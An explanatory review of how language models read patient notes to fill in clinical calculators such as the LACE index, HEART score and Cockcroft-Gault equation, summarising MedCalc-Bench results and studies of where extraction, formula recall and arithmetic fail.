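# Language models as clinical calculators: reading the inputs from patient notes, and the safety of the resulting scores

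## What a clinical calculator is and what a language model must do to use one

A clinical calculator is a fixed formula or scoring rule that turns facts about a patient into a number used in care. Clinicians use these numbers to estimate how well the kidneys are working, choose a drug dose, grade the severity of a pneumonia or date a pregnancy. Some calculators only convert one unit or drug dose into another. Others condense a large clinical study into a few questions that a nurse can answer at the bedside. Many clinicians use MDCalc, a website that computes the result from the patient values they enter. An input (researchers also write "parameter") is a fact that the calculator needs, such as age, serum creatinine or a history of stroke, and the derived score is the number it produces.

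Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a patient's notes, pick out the inputs and return the score. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) list medication dosing, organ function assessment and prognosis among the decisions that rely on these calculations, and warn that even small errors can have serious clinical consequences.

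### Equations and scoring rules

Equation-based calculators put values into a formula. A standard example is the Cockcroft-Gault equation, which estimates creatinine clearance, the rate at which the kidneys remove a waste product of muscle from the blood:

creatinine clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight × s ÷ (72 × serum creatinine)

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and serum creatinine in milligrams per decilitre; s is 1 for men and 0.85 for women. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works through the formula for an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg, is 163 cm tall and has a creatinine of 1.4. His result is (140 − 87) × 48 ÷ (72 × 1.4), or 25.2 mL/min. The calculator also includes conventions for choosing the inputs. Height is not in the formula, but users often replace a patient's actual weight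 with an "ideal" or "adjusted" weight that depends on height. The instructions that came with the question call for this man's actual weight because he is underweight. His ideal weight, 59.6 kg, would have given 31.3 mL/min, about a quarter more.

Rule-based calculators add up points for criteria that the patient meets. The HEART score, used for emergency department patients with chest pain, is named after its five parts: history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle). Each part earns zero, one or two points, for a total between 0 and 10. Zhong and colleagues describe a 47-year-old man with a slightly suspicious history, a normal electrocardiogram, and troponin at more than three times the upper limit of normal. He has diabetes and hypertension and takes atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. His age earns one point and his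 troponin two. If the reader infers high cholesterol from the atorvastatin, he has three risk factors instead of two, which earn two points and bring his total to 5.

The ages 45 and 65 in the HEART score are cut-offs, values at which an input earns points or a score changes risk group. Some inputs subtract points. For example, the modified Centor score for streptococcal sore throat subtracts one point for patients aged 45 or over. Rule-based scores are whole numbers. Most equations return a decimal, though the pregnancy calculators return a date or a length of time.

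### Why anyone asks a language model to do this

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Given a document and an instruction, it writes a reply one fragment at a time. It was not built as a calculator, and ordinary software has handled the arithmetic of clinical scores for decades, but that software could not read patient notes to find the inputs.

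*Assessing the Performance of a Modified LACE Index (LACE-rt)* (El Morr, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2017) describes wards at a Toronto hospital where nurses scored each patient's risk of readmission without a language model. The nurses opened the electronic chart, worked out four values and typed them into a program, which computed the score. Staff told the researchers that they often looked up and recorded these values quickly. Much of what a nurse looks for in such a chart is in patient notes, which are free text and may run to several pages in no fixed order. Notes differ from vignettes, which are short cases written or edited for teaching or testing. A language model can read the notes and return a value for each input. Zhong and colleagues give further reasons for using a model, noting that manual calculation is slow and prone to error and that a global shortage of health workers is expected.

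### Three abilities and two stages

*MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides using a clinical calculator into three abilities. The model must know the calculator's equation or scoring rule. It must also find the inputs in the note and record each with the right value, unit and date, which is called parameter extraction. Finally, it must compute the result.

The model must know the rule's exact coefficients and cut-offs, because an error in one can make the score wrong for every patient. Extracting the inputs takes medical knowledge as well as careful reading. "HbA1c" and "glycohemoglobin" are the same blood test, and a clinician would infer hypertension from a blood pressure of 160/100 even if the note never used the word. The computation ranges from adding four small numbers to formulas that few people could work out by hand. The MDRD equation, another estimate of kidney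 function, multiplies 175 by creatinine to the power −1.154 and by age to the power −0.203, then applies coefficients for sex and race.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, put the same job into mathematical form, with two functions. Call the patient's record C and the requested score q. The score breaks down into m smaller questions, q₁ to qₘ, one for each input. An extractor f answers each of them from the record:

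xᵢ = f(C, qᵢ)

The answer xᵢ is a number, a category (which includes a plain yes or no) or the marker N/A, "not available", when nobody can extract the fact from the record. An aggregation function g, which holds the calculator's rule, then maps the full list of answers to the score:

y = g(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ)

If any answer is N/A or out of range, the score is N/A too. Declining to give a score is called abstention.

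The extractor requires judgement, whether a clinician or a model does the reading. The aggregation function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output, so ordinary program code can run it without any judgement. The scheme has no separate symbol for knowledge of the rule, but both the list of smaller questions and g depend on it. A model that misremembers a six-month window for counting emergency visits as twelve months may read the record faultlessly and still count the wrong visits.

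Separating the inputs from the rule makes mistakes easier to trace. A wrong score must come from a wrong input, a wrong rule or both, and anyone who can see the list x₁ to xₘ can check which. Many systems instead have the model recall the rule, read the note and calculate the score in one continuous piece of text. Zhong and colleagues point out that a small error can then corrupt the answer with no indication of where it occurred.

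### A worked example: the LACE index

The LACE index estimates the chance that a patient will die or have an unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues (2010) describe how they built it in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death*, using 48 variables for 4,812 patients discharged from 11 hospitals in Ontario. Only four variables predicted the outcome independently: length of stay, acuity of the admission, comorbidity (other illnesses) and emergency department use. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to half of the patients, divided each variable's coefficient by the smallest one and rounded the results to whole points. A patient with a total score of S has an expected risk of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bS)), where a is the regression's intercept and b is the smallest coefficient. This risk rises from 2.0% at a score of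 0 to 43.7% at the maximum of 19.

Ye and colleagues apply the index to a short invented record of a 72-year-old man who is admitted through the emergency department with worsening heart failure and stays four days. He has diabetes and a recorded comorbidity index of 2, and he visited the emergency department twice in the last five months.

| Input | How the points work | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
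| Length of stay | Under 1 day: 0; 1, 2 or 3 days: 1, 2 or 3; 4–6 days: 4; 7–13 days: 5; 14 days or more: 7 | 4 days | 4 |
| Emergency admission | No: 0; yes: 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Charlson comorbidity index | 0 to 3: same number of points; 4 or more: 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency visits in the previous six months | 0 to 3: same number of points; 4 or more: 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **11** |

In the notation above, f returns the list (4 days, emergency, 2, 2), and g converts it to a score of 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11, which corresponds to an expected risk of 14.4%. Now suppose a reader, human or machine, gets only one input wrong.

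| Reading of the record | Sum | Score | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 | 11 | 14.4% |
| Stay taken as 3 days | 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 | 10 | 12.2% |
| Earlier emergency visits missed | 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 | 9 | 10.3% |
| Emergency admission missed | 4 + 0 + 2 + 2 | 8 | 8.7% |
| Present arrival counted as a third visit | 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 | 12 | 17.0% |

Two of these slips lower the patient's score below 10, and hospitals commonly treat patients who score 10 or more as high risk. El Morr and colleagues used that cutoff in Toronto, with a version of LACE that counted the length of the previous stay instead of the current one. Patients at 10 or above returned within 30 days in 23.9% of cases, compared with 10.6% for those below. An action threshold is a score at which guidelines recommend a different treatment or place of care, and the LACE cutoff works in much the same way. For patients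 above it, the review *Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies* lists a clinic visit within seven days, home nursing and checks by telephone. This man could therefore miss out on follow-up if a reader overlooks his emergency admission.

Some misreadings do not change the score, so a correct total is weak evidence that every input was correct. If the reader had taken the stay as five or six days, the total would have been the same, because the rule gives the same points for any stay of four to six days.

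The comorbidity input adds a further difficulty because it is itself the result of a rule-based calculator, the Charlson index, which assigns points for each chronic disease. The record gives a Charlson index of 2. But under the weights that van Walraven and colleagues published with LACE, heart failure earns two points and diabetes without complications earns one, for a total of 3. A model that reads the record correctly can therefore arrive at a LACE score of 11 if it copies the stated value, or 12 if it calculates the index from the diagnoses.

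Even a correctly calculated LACE score is an uncertain predictor of death or readmission. Van Walraven and colleagues tested the index on a million other Ontario patients. When a patient who died or was readmitted was compared with one who had neither outcome, the first had the higher score about 68% of the time; chance alone would give 50%. Misreading an input from the patient's notes adds to that uncertainty.

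### MedCalc-Bench, the usual test

Most of the evidence on how well models do this comes from MedCalc-Bench, a public test that Khandekar and colleagues released in 2024. It covers 55 calculators that MDCalc listed as popular, 36 of them equation-based and 19 rule-based. Each test case has a patient note, a question that asks for a particular score, a reference label (the answer counted as correct) and a step-by-step explanation of that answer. The original test set has 1,047 cases.

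The team pooled more than 180,000 public notes: anonymised case reports from medical journals, vignettes from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and synthetic cases written for earlier research competitions. GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, GPT-4 extracted the inputs, and medical professionals checked and corrected the extracted values. This yielded usable notes for only 34 calculators. The team generated notes from templates for ten others, all equation-based, and clinicians wrote notes for the remaining eleven, all rule-based. Code then computed the benchmark's reference labels from the inputs. These labels therefore depend on both an extractor and an aggregation function, and either can fail. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the original test labels are wrong or impossible to compute.

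The cases vary widely in difficulty. Equation-based calculators in the set need one to seven inputs, and rule-based ones need three to 31. Notes average 891 words for laboratory calculators but only 25 for pregnancy-date calculators, where the questions are longer than the notes, averaging 67 words.

Marking depends on the type of calculator. Rule-based scores and dates must match the reference label exactly, so a HEART score of 4 in place of 5 counts as just as wrong as a score of 0. For the other equations, an answer counts as correct if it falls within 5% of the label, which in the Cockcroft-Gault case above is between 23.98 and 26.50 mL/min. A model that misread the man's age as 88 would answer 24.8 and be marked correct, while one that misread his creatinine as 1.5 would answer 23.6 and be marked wrong.

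The first results were poor. GPT-4, the best model that Khandekar and colleagues tried, got 20.8% of cases right when it had to answer immediately, 37.9% when it could reason step by step, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. In October 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported 86.7% for a system in which one model writes the calculator as code and a much smaller one reads the notes. They also cite 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it can run its own code. Both results are on a corrected edition of the benchmark with 1,100 test cases, so the rise since 2024 reflects repaired labels and the use of code as well as better models. Krohn-Grimberghe, who collected the published scores in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn’t Measure What You Think* (2026), cautions that they come from different versions of the dataset and cannot be compared directly.

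Khandekar and colleagues call passing the test "a necessary (but not sufficient) condition" for using a model to do clinical calculations. One reason it is not sufficient is that the test questions name the score to calculate. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) points out that physicians more often describe a clinical goal without specifying a calculator.

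## Finding the inputs in the text: stated, implied and negated facts

Extracting an age or a weight is little more than copying it from the note. Many inputs of rule-based calculators take more thought, because the reader has to decide whether a prescription, a blood pressure or a remark about a relative shows that a yes-or-no criterion is met. Zhong and colleagues analysed their system's wrong scores on MedCalc-Bench and found extraction errors mostly in such calculators, including HEART, the Charlson index and the Wells score for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung).

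### Four steps from note to value

The first step is to list the fields that the calculator requires. Zhong and colleagues listed 328 required fields for the 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench. The lists give each field's type, such as a number, a date or a yes or no, and the units and categories that the calculator accepts. When the researchers removed both the lists and the worked examples from the extraction prompt, their system's share of correct scores fell by 7.55 percentage points.

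The extractor then looks for evidence on each field. A laboratory value is usually in one place, but other facts have to be pieced together from different parts of the note. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) describes a discharge summary in which one section recorded a procedure on two vertebrae and another, more than 1,400 tokens (word fragments) later, listed a bone biopsy of the same vertebrae among results to follow up. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, failed to infer from the two sections that the patient had undergone a spinal biopsy through the skin.

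The extractor must then decide what the evidence means. Notes contain denials, suspicions, plans and relatives' illnesses as well as plain facts about the patient. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) sorts such statements into seven kinds: present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical, family history and historical. A calculator field often accepts only yes or no, so the extractor must reduce the seven kinds to two, and how it should do so depends on the criterion. For example, a past stroke counts as a yes if the criterion is previous stroke, but a past fever does not if the criterion is current fever.

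Finally, the extractor records the value in the form that the calculator accepts. With Zhong and colleagues' prompt, a measurement keeps its unit, a required value that the note doesn't support becomes "null", and an absent yes-or-no criterion becomes "false".

Whoever writes the prompt also decides how much inference to allow in the third step, and researchers have made different choices. The prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) tells the model to find relevant text first and assign a value from that text alone. If there is none, the model must answer "not documented" rather than infer what the value "probably" is from the patient's diagnosis or demographics. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) uses a looser rule, which accepts conditions that are "explicitly stated or strongly implied" and excludes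 weak or ambiguous evidence. Neither rule specifies whether a given drug is strong enough evidence of a given disease.

### From a stated number to an implied disease

The table gives one example of each common kind of input, running roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| How the fact appears | What the note contains | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Serum creatinine 1.4 mg/dL | Creatinine: 1.4 mg/dL |
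| Synonym | Glycohemoglobin 7%, for a calculator that asks for HbA1c | HbA1c: 7% |
| Negated finding | The patient denies chest pain | Chest pain: no |
| Relative's illness | The patient's sister had a heart attack at 45 | Patient's own heart attack: no; family history: yes |
| Condition implied by a measurement | Blood pressure 160/100, with no mention of hypertension | Hypertension: yes, if the calculator accepts a reading as proof |
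| Condition implied by a drug | Regular metformin, with no mention of diabetes | Diabetes: probably yes |

A list of synonyms in the prompt helps with the second row, though not reliably. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on outpatient records from a Brazilian university hospital. The team compiled 12 Portuguese expressions for hypertension. Three of the five models failed to report hypertension from a note that contained both the usual abbreviation and the full term, even though the prompt included the full term. The team ran compressed versions of the four open models so that they would fit on one workstation, which may account for some of the misses.

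Negation is harder to interpret when a clinician lists several findings and negates them all at the end than when the word "denies" stands next to a single symptom. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* identifies this habit of grouping negations as a source of ambiguity in Japanese primary care notes. A denial can also be wrong. In one of the Brazilian notes, the history recorded that the patient denied diabetes, but the note also listed long-term metformin and an HbA1c of 7%. Two models followed the denial, while the other three used the drug and the blood test to report diabetes, the answer the researchers counted as correct.

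Some calculators count relatives' illnesses as well as the patient's, so an extractor can attribute a relative's illness to the patient or count a relative who does not qualify. *URGENT 1.5* (Koper, Frenk and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch study of a modified HEART score, counts coronary disease in a parent, sibling or child under 65 as one risk factor. A previous heart attack in the patient earns the full two points for risk factors by itself. If the patient has no other risk factors, an extractor that attributes a sister's heart attack to the patient therefore gives two points instead of one. De Jesus and colleagues describe a patient who denies a family history of heart disease but reports that a grandfather had a heart attack. Models tended to record a family history in such cases, which is wrong under the Dutch definition because a grandfather is not a first-degree relative.

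People and software that prepare tests also mistake a relative's disease for the patient's own. Stinard built a set of 400 questions from the records of 43 patients, starting from automatically generated answers and correcting some by hand. A later check found eight questions whose reference answer attributed to the patient a disease that the note listed under family history.

Uncertain statements cause similar errors. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether a note supported the label "old myocardial infarction" (a past, healed heart attack). According to the note, a scan pointed to a different heart condition, and a heart attack was less likely but could not be excluded. GPT-5 answered yes because the words "myocardial infarction" appeared. The doctors were discussing a possible new event, and nothing in the note supported an old one. GPT-5's answer would add two points to the patient's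 HEART score.

Whether a measurement is enough to establish a condition depends on the wording of the calculator's criterion. Koper and colleagues define obesity as a body mass index above 30, so a recorded index of 37 meets the criterion even if nobody wrote "obese". Their criterion for hypertension is "diagnosed and/or treated", so a single reading of 160/100 from a patient in pain in an emergency department does not meet it on its own.

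### How well models read each kind

Few studies report these kinds of statement separately. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 12,592 mentions of medical problems from clinical notes, which experts had labelled for a 2010 research competition. Each model received a mention with its surrounding text and chose a label. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.937 for conditions that were present, 0.891 for absent ones, 0.805 for those of someone other than the patient and 0.692 for possible ones. A much smaller model that the team had trained for the task did better on all four, scoring 0.975 on absent conditions and 0.943 on other people's, but only 0.759 on possible ones. The researchers work for a company that sells such software, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and only 131 of the mentions concerned another person. It is still plausible that possible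 conditions are the hardest to label, since readers often disagree about what "possible" covers.

In that test the note always names the condition, but Yang and colleagues examined cases where it does not. Each of their 823 cases pairs a discharge summary with a diagnosis or procedure, and the model must decide whether the summary supports it. In the 352 positive cases, professional coders had assigned a billing code for the diagnosis or procedure, but two earlier OpenAI models had both judged it unrelated to the text. Annotators with medical training then confirmed these cases. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, reached an F1 of 0.62. F1 combines recall, the share of true conditions that a model finds, with precision, the share of its positive answers that are true. Because the researchers selected cases that earlier models had missed, the result exaggerates how often a model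 would fail on ordinary notes.

In the same study, the instructions made a large difference. GPT-5 found 175 of the 352 when the prompt explained that a note can imply a condition, as a low haemoglobin implies anaemia, and 85 without that explanation. The explanation also raised its false alarms on the 471 negative cases from 86 to 102, but 16 more false alarms is a small increase compared with 90 more correct findings. When the researchers added a sentence that spelled out the link between the evidence and the condition, GPT-5 found more conditions (241) and raised fewer false alarms (77).

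*EarlyDx* (2026), a test of diagnosis from emergency department records, supports the same conclusion. It calls a diagnosis explicit if all the main words of its title occur in the record. Models not trained on the task recovered 37–65% of the explicit diagnoses. On the rest, general-purpose models recovered 9–31% and medical ones 3–6%. A clinician who did the same task found 45% of the explicit diagnoses and showed no such gap. Making a diagnosis is harder than filling in a calculator field, and this definition counts a plain synonym as implicit, so the percentages do not apply to calculators. The clinician's result suggests, however, that the implicit diagnoses were not simply harder for everyone. A small model trained on the task narrowed the gap, recovering 74% of the explicit diagnoses and 56% of the others.

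Ordinary notes mix stated and implied conditions. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 46 models found 29 conditions in 380 notes from two US hospitals. Readers of these notes sometimes had to infer a condition from drugs or test results. The four commercial models, all from 2024 or earlier, found 61–67% of the conditions that human readers had marked. Results varied widely by condition, with the GPT and Claude models reaching an F1 of about 93% for hypertension but about 77% for drug abuse.

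Extraction programs had these weaknesses before language models reached this size. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *MedError*, classified 1,187 mistakes by four earlier programs, two of which used hand-written rules. Implied facts and negation were among the three most frequent causes.

### The HEART score and the atorvastatin

In one of Zhong and colleagues' cases, the score depends on an implied input. The patient is the 47-year-old man with chest pain from the previous section, and the reader has to infer high cholesterol from his atorvastatin. Seven of the eight values that the researchers list from the extraction model were right, but the model recorded high cholesterol as "false". The program that computes the score therefore counted only his diabetes and hypertension as risk factors and returned a 4, while the reference label is 5.

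This error would probably not have changed his care. Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment*, put scores from 4 to 6 in one band, and hospitals generally admit patients in that band for observation.

It is less clear that the model was wrong about the patient. Doctors prescribe atorvastatin to lower cholesterol, but they also prescribe statins to prevent cardiovascular disease in people whose cholesterol is not high, including many with diabetes and people who have had a heart attack or stroke. This man's diabetes could explain the prescription by itself, so the drug makes high cholesterol likely but not certain.

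The answer also depends on which version of the HEART criteria the calculator follows. Koper and colleagues count high cholesterol that is "diagnosed and/or treated", so a statin prescribed for high cholesterol is enough. *The HEART score in predicting major adverse cardiac events*, a plan for a review of the score's accuracy, lists only "diagnosed hypercholesterolaemia", so a statin alone does not count. Koper and colleagues also accepted any earlier laboratory result with LDL cholesterol above 3.2 mmol/L, and 83% of their 96 patients met the criterion. They suggest that their wider definition may explain the high figure. A reference label of 5 therefore assumes both a broad definition and that the statin was prescribed for high cholesterol. Koper and colleagues had two investigators assess each element independently, with a third to settle disagreements, whereas a single reading by an extraction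 model has no such check.

Some drugs are better evidence of a disease than others. Yang and colleagues describe a note that never mentions kidney failure but lists calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide. GPT-5 answered that the note did not support kidney failure, but the experts disagreed with that answer. Furosemide alone would be weak evidence, because many people with heart failure take it. Calcium acetate is much stronger evidence, because dialysis patients routinely take it to control phosphate, and the combination is stronger still. An extractor that ignores drugs will miss diseases that any clinician would recognise, but it will add diseases that patients do not have if it treats every drug as proof of its most common use.

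De Jesus and colleagues report results for all six HEART risk factors, using the notes of 155 cardiology outpatients. They measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on patients who have a condition and its accuracy on patients who don't. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Risk factor | Qwen-32B | GPT-4o mini | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
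| Diabetes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Family history of coronary disease | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Smoking | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| High cholesterol or other abnormal blood fats | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Hypertension | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Abnormal blood fats, which include high cholesterol, were among the hardest inputs for these models. The figures for hypertension are low compared with Mukherjee and colleagues' 93%, partly because of the measure used. The Brazilian models also had a high F1 for hypertension, averaging above 0.80. F1 ignores patients whom a model correctly identifies as not having the condition, so when most patients have it, a model can score well by answering yes too often. A false yes adds points to a risk score, just as a missed diagnosis removes them. These are small or older models, and the researchers refined the prompts on the same records they used for testing, so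 the table is a better guide to which inputs are hard than to how well a current model would perform.

### Why 97% per input is not 97% per score

Zhong and colleagues' extraction model matched the reference on 97.47% of individual inputs, which sounds close to perfect. A score needs all its inputs, however. If a model reads each input correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n inputs is wrong is

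1 − pⁿ

The 55 calculators have 328 fields, an average of about six each. At p = 0.9747 and n = 6, about 14% of cases would contain at least one wrong input. The share would be 5% for a calculator with two inputs and 55% for one with 31, the largest number in the original MedCalc-Bench.

In practice, fewer scores went wrong. Of the 1,100 test cases, 80 (7.3%) ended in a wrong answer with at least one wrong input, about half of what the formula predicts. (Another 66 answers were wrong although every input was right, because of faults in the generated code or mismatches with the answer format that the benchmark expects.)

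Part of the explanation is that errors cluster. With an average of 20 test cases per calculator, the model had to fill in roughly 6,560 fields, and an error rate of 2.53% means about 166 wrong values. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 156 cases. But a model that reads implied conditions poorly may miss several in the same note, and two or three wrong inputs in one case produce only one wrong score. If clustering explained the whole gap, the 80 cases would contain about two wrong inputs each.

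Other errors do not change the score. The HEART score gives one point for one or two risk factors and two points for three or more. Missing a single risk factor therefore lowers the total only if the patient has exactly one or exactly three. The man with the atorvastatin had three by the benchmark's count. If he had also smoked, the same mistake would have left his score unchanged. With an equation, a small misreading can still give a result within the benchmark's 5% tolerance. Zhong and colleagues' published totals do not separate the part of the gap that comes from clustering from the part that comes from harmless errors.

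Easy inputs such as ages, weights and laboratory values also raise the average, while errors are concentrated in the criteria that need interpretation. Zhong and colleagues break the 97.47% down by type of calculator, but not by whether the note stated, implied or negated the fact, so accuracy on implied conditions could be much lower. They also found that GLM-4, one of the alternative extraction models, extracted a high share of inputs correctly without a corresponding gain in correct scores. They attribute this to cases in which the model gets most inputs right but misses the one that decides the result.

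The formula also gives developers a rough target. If errors are independent, a model would need to read 99.1% of inputs correctly for 95% of cases to have no wrong inputs when the calculator takes six inputs, and 99.7% when it takes 20.

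## Which step fails: recalling the rule, reading the note or computing the result

A model can arrive at a wrong score by misremembering the rule, misreading the note or miscalculating the result. Each failure needs a different remedy. Supplying the formula helps a model that has forgotten it, and program code can do the arithmetic, but neither helps the model decide whether to infer high cholesterol from a prescription for atorvastatin.

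Researchers disagree about which failure is most common, partly because they gave models different amounts of help and different kinds of facts to find. In 2024 Khandekar and colleagues attributed most of GPT-4's errors, when it worked unaided, to getting the rule wrong. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, concluded that models read a case almost perfectly and fail at the calculation. Zhong and colleagues, whose system left the calculation to code, traced more of its errors to reading than to the code.

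### GPT-4's errors in 2024

Khandekar and colleagues sorted wrong answers into knowledge errors (the wrong equation or rule), extraction errors (a wrong input) and computation errors. GPT-4 made a computation error when estimating LDL cholesterol, which a common formula gives as total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol minus a fifth of the triglycerides. It recalled the formula and found the right values (215, 10 and 385) but answered 142 instead of 128.

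The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the errors. They checked 200 of its decisions by hand and found 89% correct. If an answer contained several errors, they counted only the earliest, reasoning that a model with the wrong rule will probably look for the wrong inputs too. The table gives the results for GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step, with and without a worked example for the same calculator in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. Without an example, 46% of cases had neither a rule error nor a reading error. Computation errors occurred in 8% of all cases, which is 17% of that 46%.

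| Earliest error | Share of all cases, no example | Share of all cases, with example | Failure rate among cases still correct, no example | Failure rate among cases still correct, with example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the rule | 35% | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| Reading the note | 19% | 13% | 29% | 16% |
| Computing the result | 8% | 16% | 17% | 24% |

Knowledge errors made up 57% of GPT-4's wrong answers without an example and 40% with one, while the share of computation errors rose from 13% to 33%. With the example, more cases reached the computation with the right rule and inputs (67 in 100 instead of 46), so there were more chances for the arithmetic to fail. The example is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at arithmetic. At the old failure rate, those 67 cases would have produced about 12 of the 16 computation errors. The other four probably came from harder sums, in calculators whose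 rules GPT-4 could not recall unaided. The original computation error rate, 8% of all cases, therefore understated how often GPT-4 miscalculated, because it excluded bad arithmetic in answers that already had the wrong rule or a wrong input.

Smaller models show the same effect more strongly. When the models were given an example, Llama 3-8B's computation errors rose from 13% to 29% of cases, and Mistral-7B's extraction errors rose from 11% to 33%. Some of these may not be model errors, because the counts rely on the original reference labels, many of which Ye and colleagues consider wrong.

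### Marking every step

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, marked each step separately. They removed 108 faulty cases from MedCalc-Bench, which left 940, and used a second language model to compare the formula, the extracted values and the final answer with the reference, and to check the arithmetic separately. An answer had to pass all four checks to count as correct. GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.7% under the benchmark's usual marking and 43.6% under this method.

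One case shows how a wrong formula can pass unnoticed. A 57-year-old man had a blood sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527. High glucose draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so clinicians correct for it, here with the formula 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100), which gives 137.2. The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 and answered 135.4. It used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100, but the benchmark allows a 5% error, so it accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1. The correction is only 10.2, so a model could leave out two-thirds of it and still pass.

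Only part of GPT-4o's 19-point drop comes from such hidden mistakes, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance for equations, from within 5% to within 0.005 for an answer with two decimal places. It is unclear how strictly the judge applied this limit, since it was also instructed to accept reasonable rounding.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the errors into eight types. Unlike Khandekar and colleagues, they recorded every type of error in an answer, so one answer can appear in several rows of the table below. The counts are for Llama 3.1-8B, another small Meta model. They tested it without help, with code to do the arithmetic, with the relevant formula retrieved from a library, and with both.

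| Type of error | Example | No help | Code only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | Leaving "recent surgery" out of the Wells score | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Missing input | Calculating without the patient's weight | 308 | 430 | 142 | 131 |
| Wrong value extracted | Using yesterday's creatinine | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | Scoring "trace ascites" (a little fluid in the abdomen) as none | 305 | 318 | 238 | 223 |
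| Missing adjustment | Omitting the factor of 0.85 for women | 148 | 93 | 44 | 43 |
| Unit conversion | Entering 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL | 204 | 181 | 107 | 83 |
| Arithmetic | Adding 1 + 2 + 1 and writing 5 | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Rounding | Rounding too far to stay within the tolerance | 11 | 17 | 35 | 22 |

Code alone removed most of the arithmetic errors but did not reduce the formula errors, since a program that runs the wrong formula still gives the wrong answer. Retrieved formulas alone removed most of the formula errors but not the arithmetic errors. With both, formula errors fell by 78% and arithmetic errors by 83%, but wrong values fell by only 21% and clinical misinterpretations by 27%. Errors in reading the note, which include missing inputs, wrong values and misinterpretations, fell from 914 with no help to 591 with both kinds, but their share of all errors rose from 37% to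 60%.

Missing inputs account for more than half of that fall. A formula also lists what to look for, so a model that fails to recall that a score includes recent surgery is unlikely to look for it in the note. Some apparent reading errors are therefore failures of recall. The figures for code alone support this. When the model had to write a program without being given the formula, it missed more inputs and extracted more wrong values than it did with no help.

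Wang and colleagues compared the judge with two medically trained experts on 46 answers. It agreed with the experts on 90% of the formulas but only 78% of the extracted values, where the experts agreed with each other 85% of the time. Marking errors could not explain the fall in formula errors from 757 to 170, but they could account for some of the fall in wrong values from 301 to 237. The improvement in reading is therefore much less certain than the improvements in the other two steps.

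Retrieving formulas also improved overall accuracy more than using code did. In a separate test, the complete system scored 64.7%, compared with 53.1% without code and 25.6% without the retrieved formulas.

### Giving the model the formula

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn’t Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model has memorised formulas, which doctors don't need to do because they use a calculator. To test this, he added each calculator's formula or scoring rule, input definitions and expected units to the prompt. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on the 1,100 cases of the corrected benchmark. Further instructions on how to choose the right hospital visit and work through the steps added only half a percentage point.

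He then gave the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong to a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could also search the web and use tools. It solved 140 of them. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of the other 58 to faults in the benchmark and 29 to the model, and considers ten too ambiguous to judge. From these results he estimates how many percentage points of accuracy each step costs:

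| Step | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the formula | About 30 points | GLM-4.6V's gain when it received the specification |
| Arithmetic | 5 to 13 points | The gap between the GLM models with the specification and GPT-5.2-Thinking |
| Extracting the inputs | 3 to 5 points | What GPT-5.2-Thinking still got wrong |

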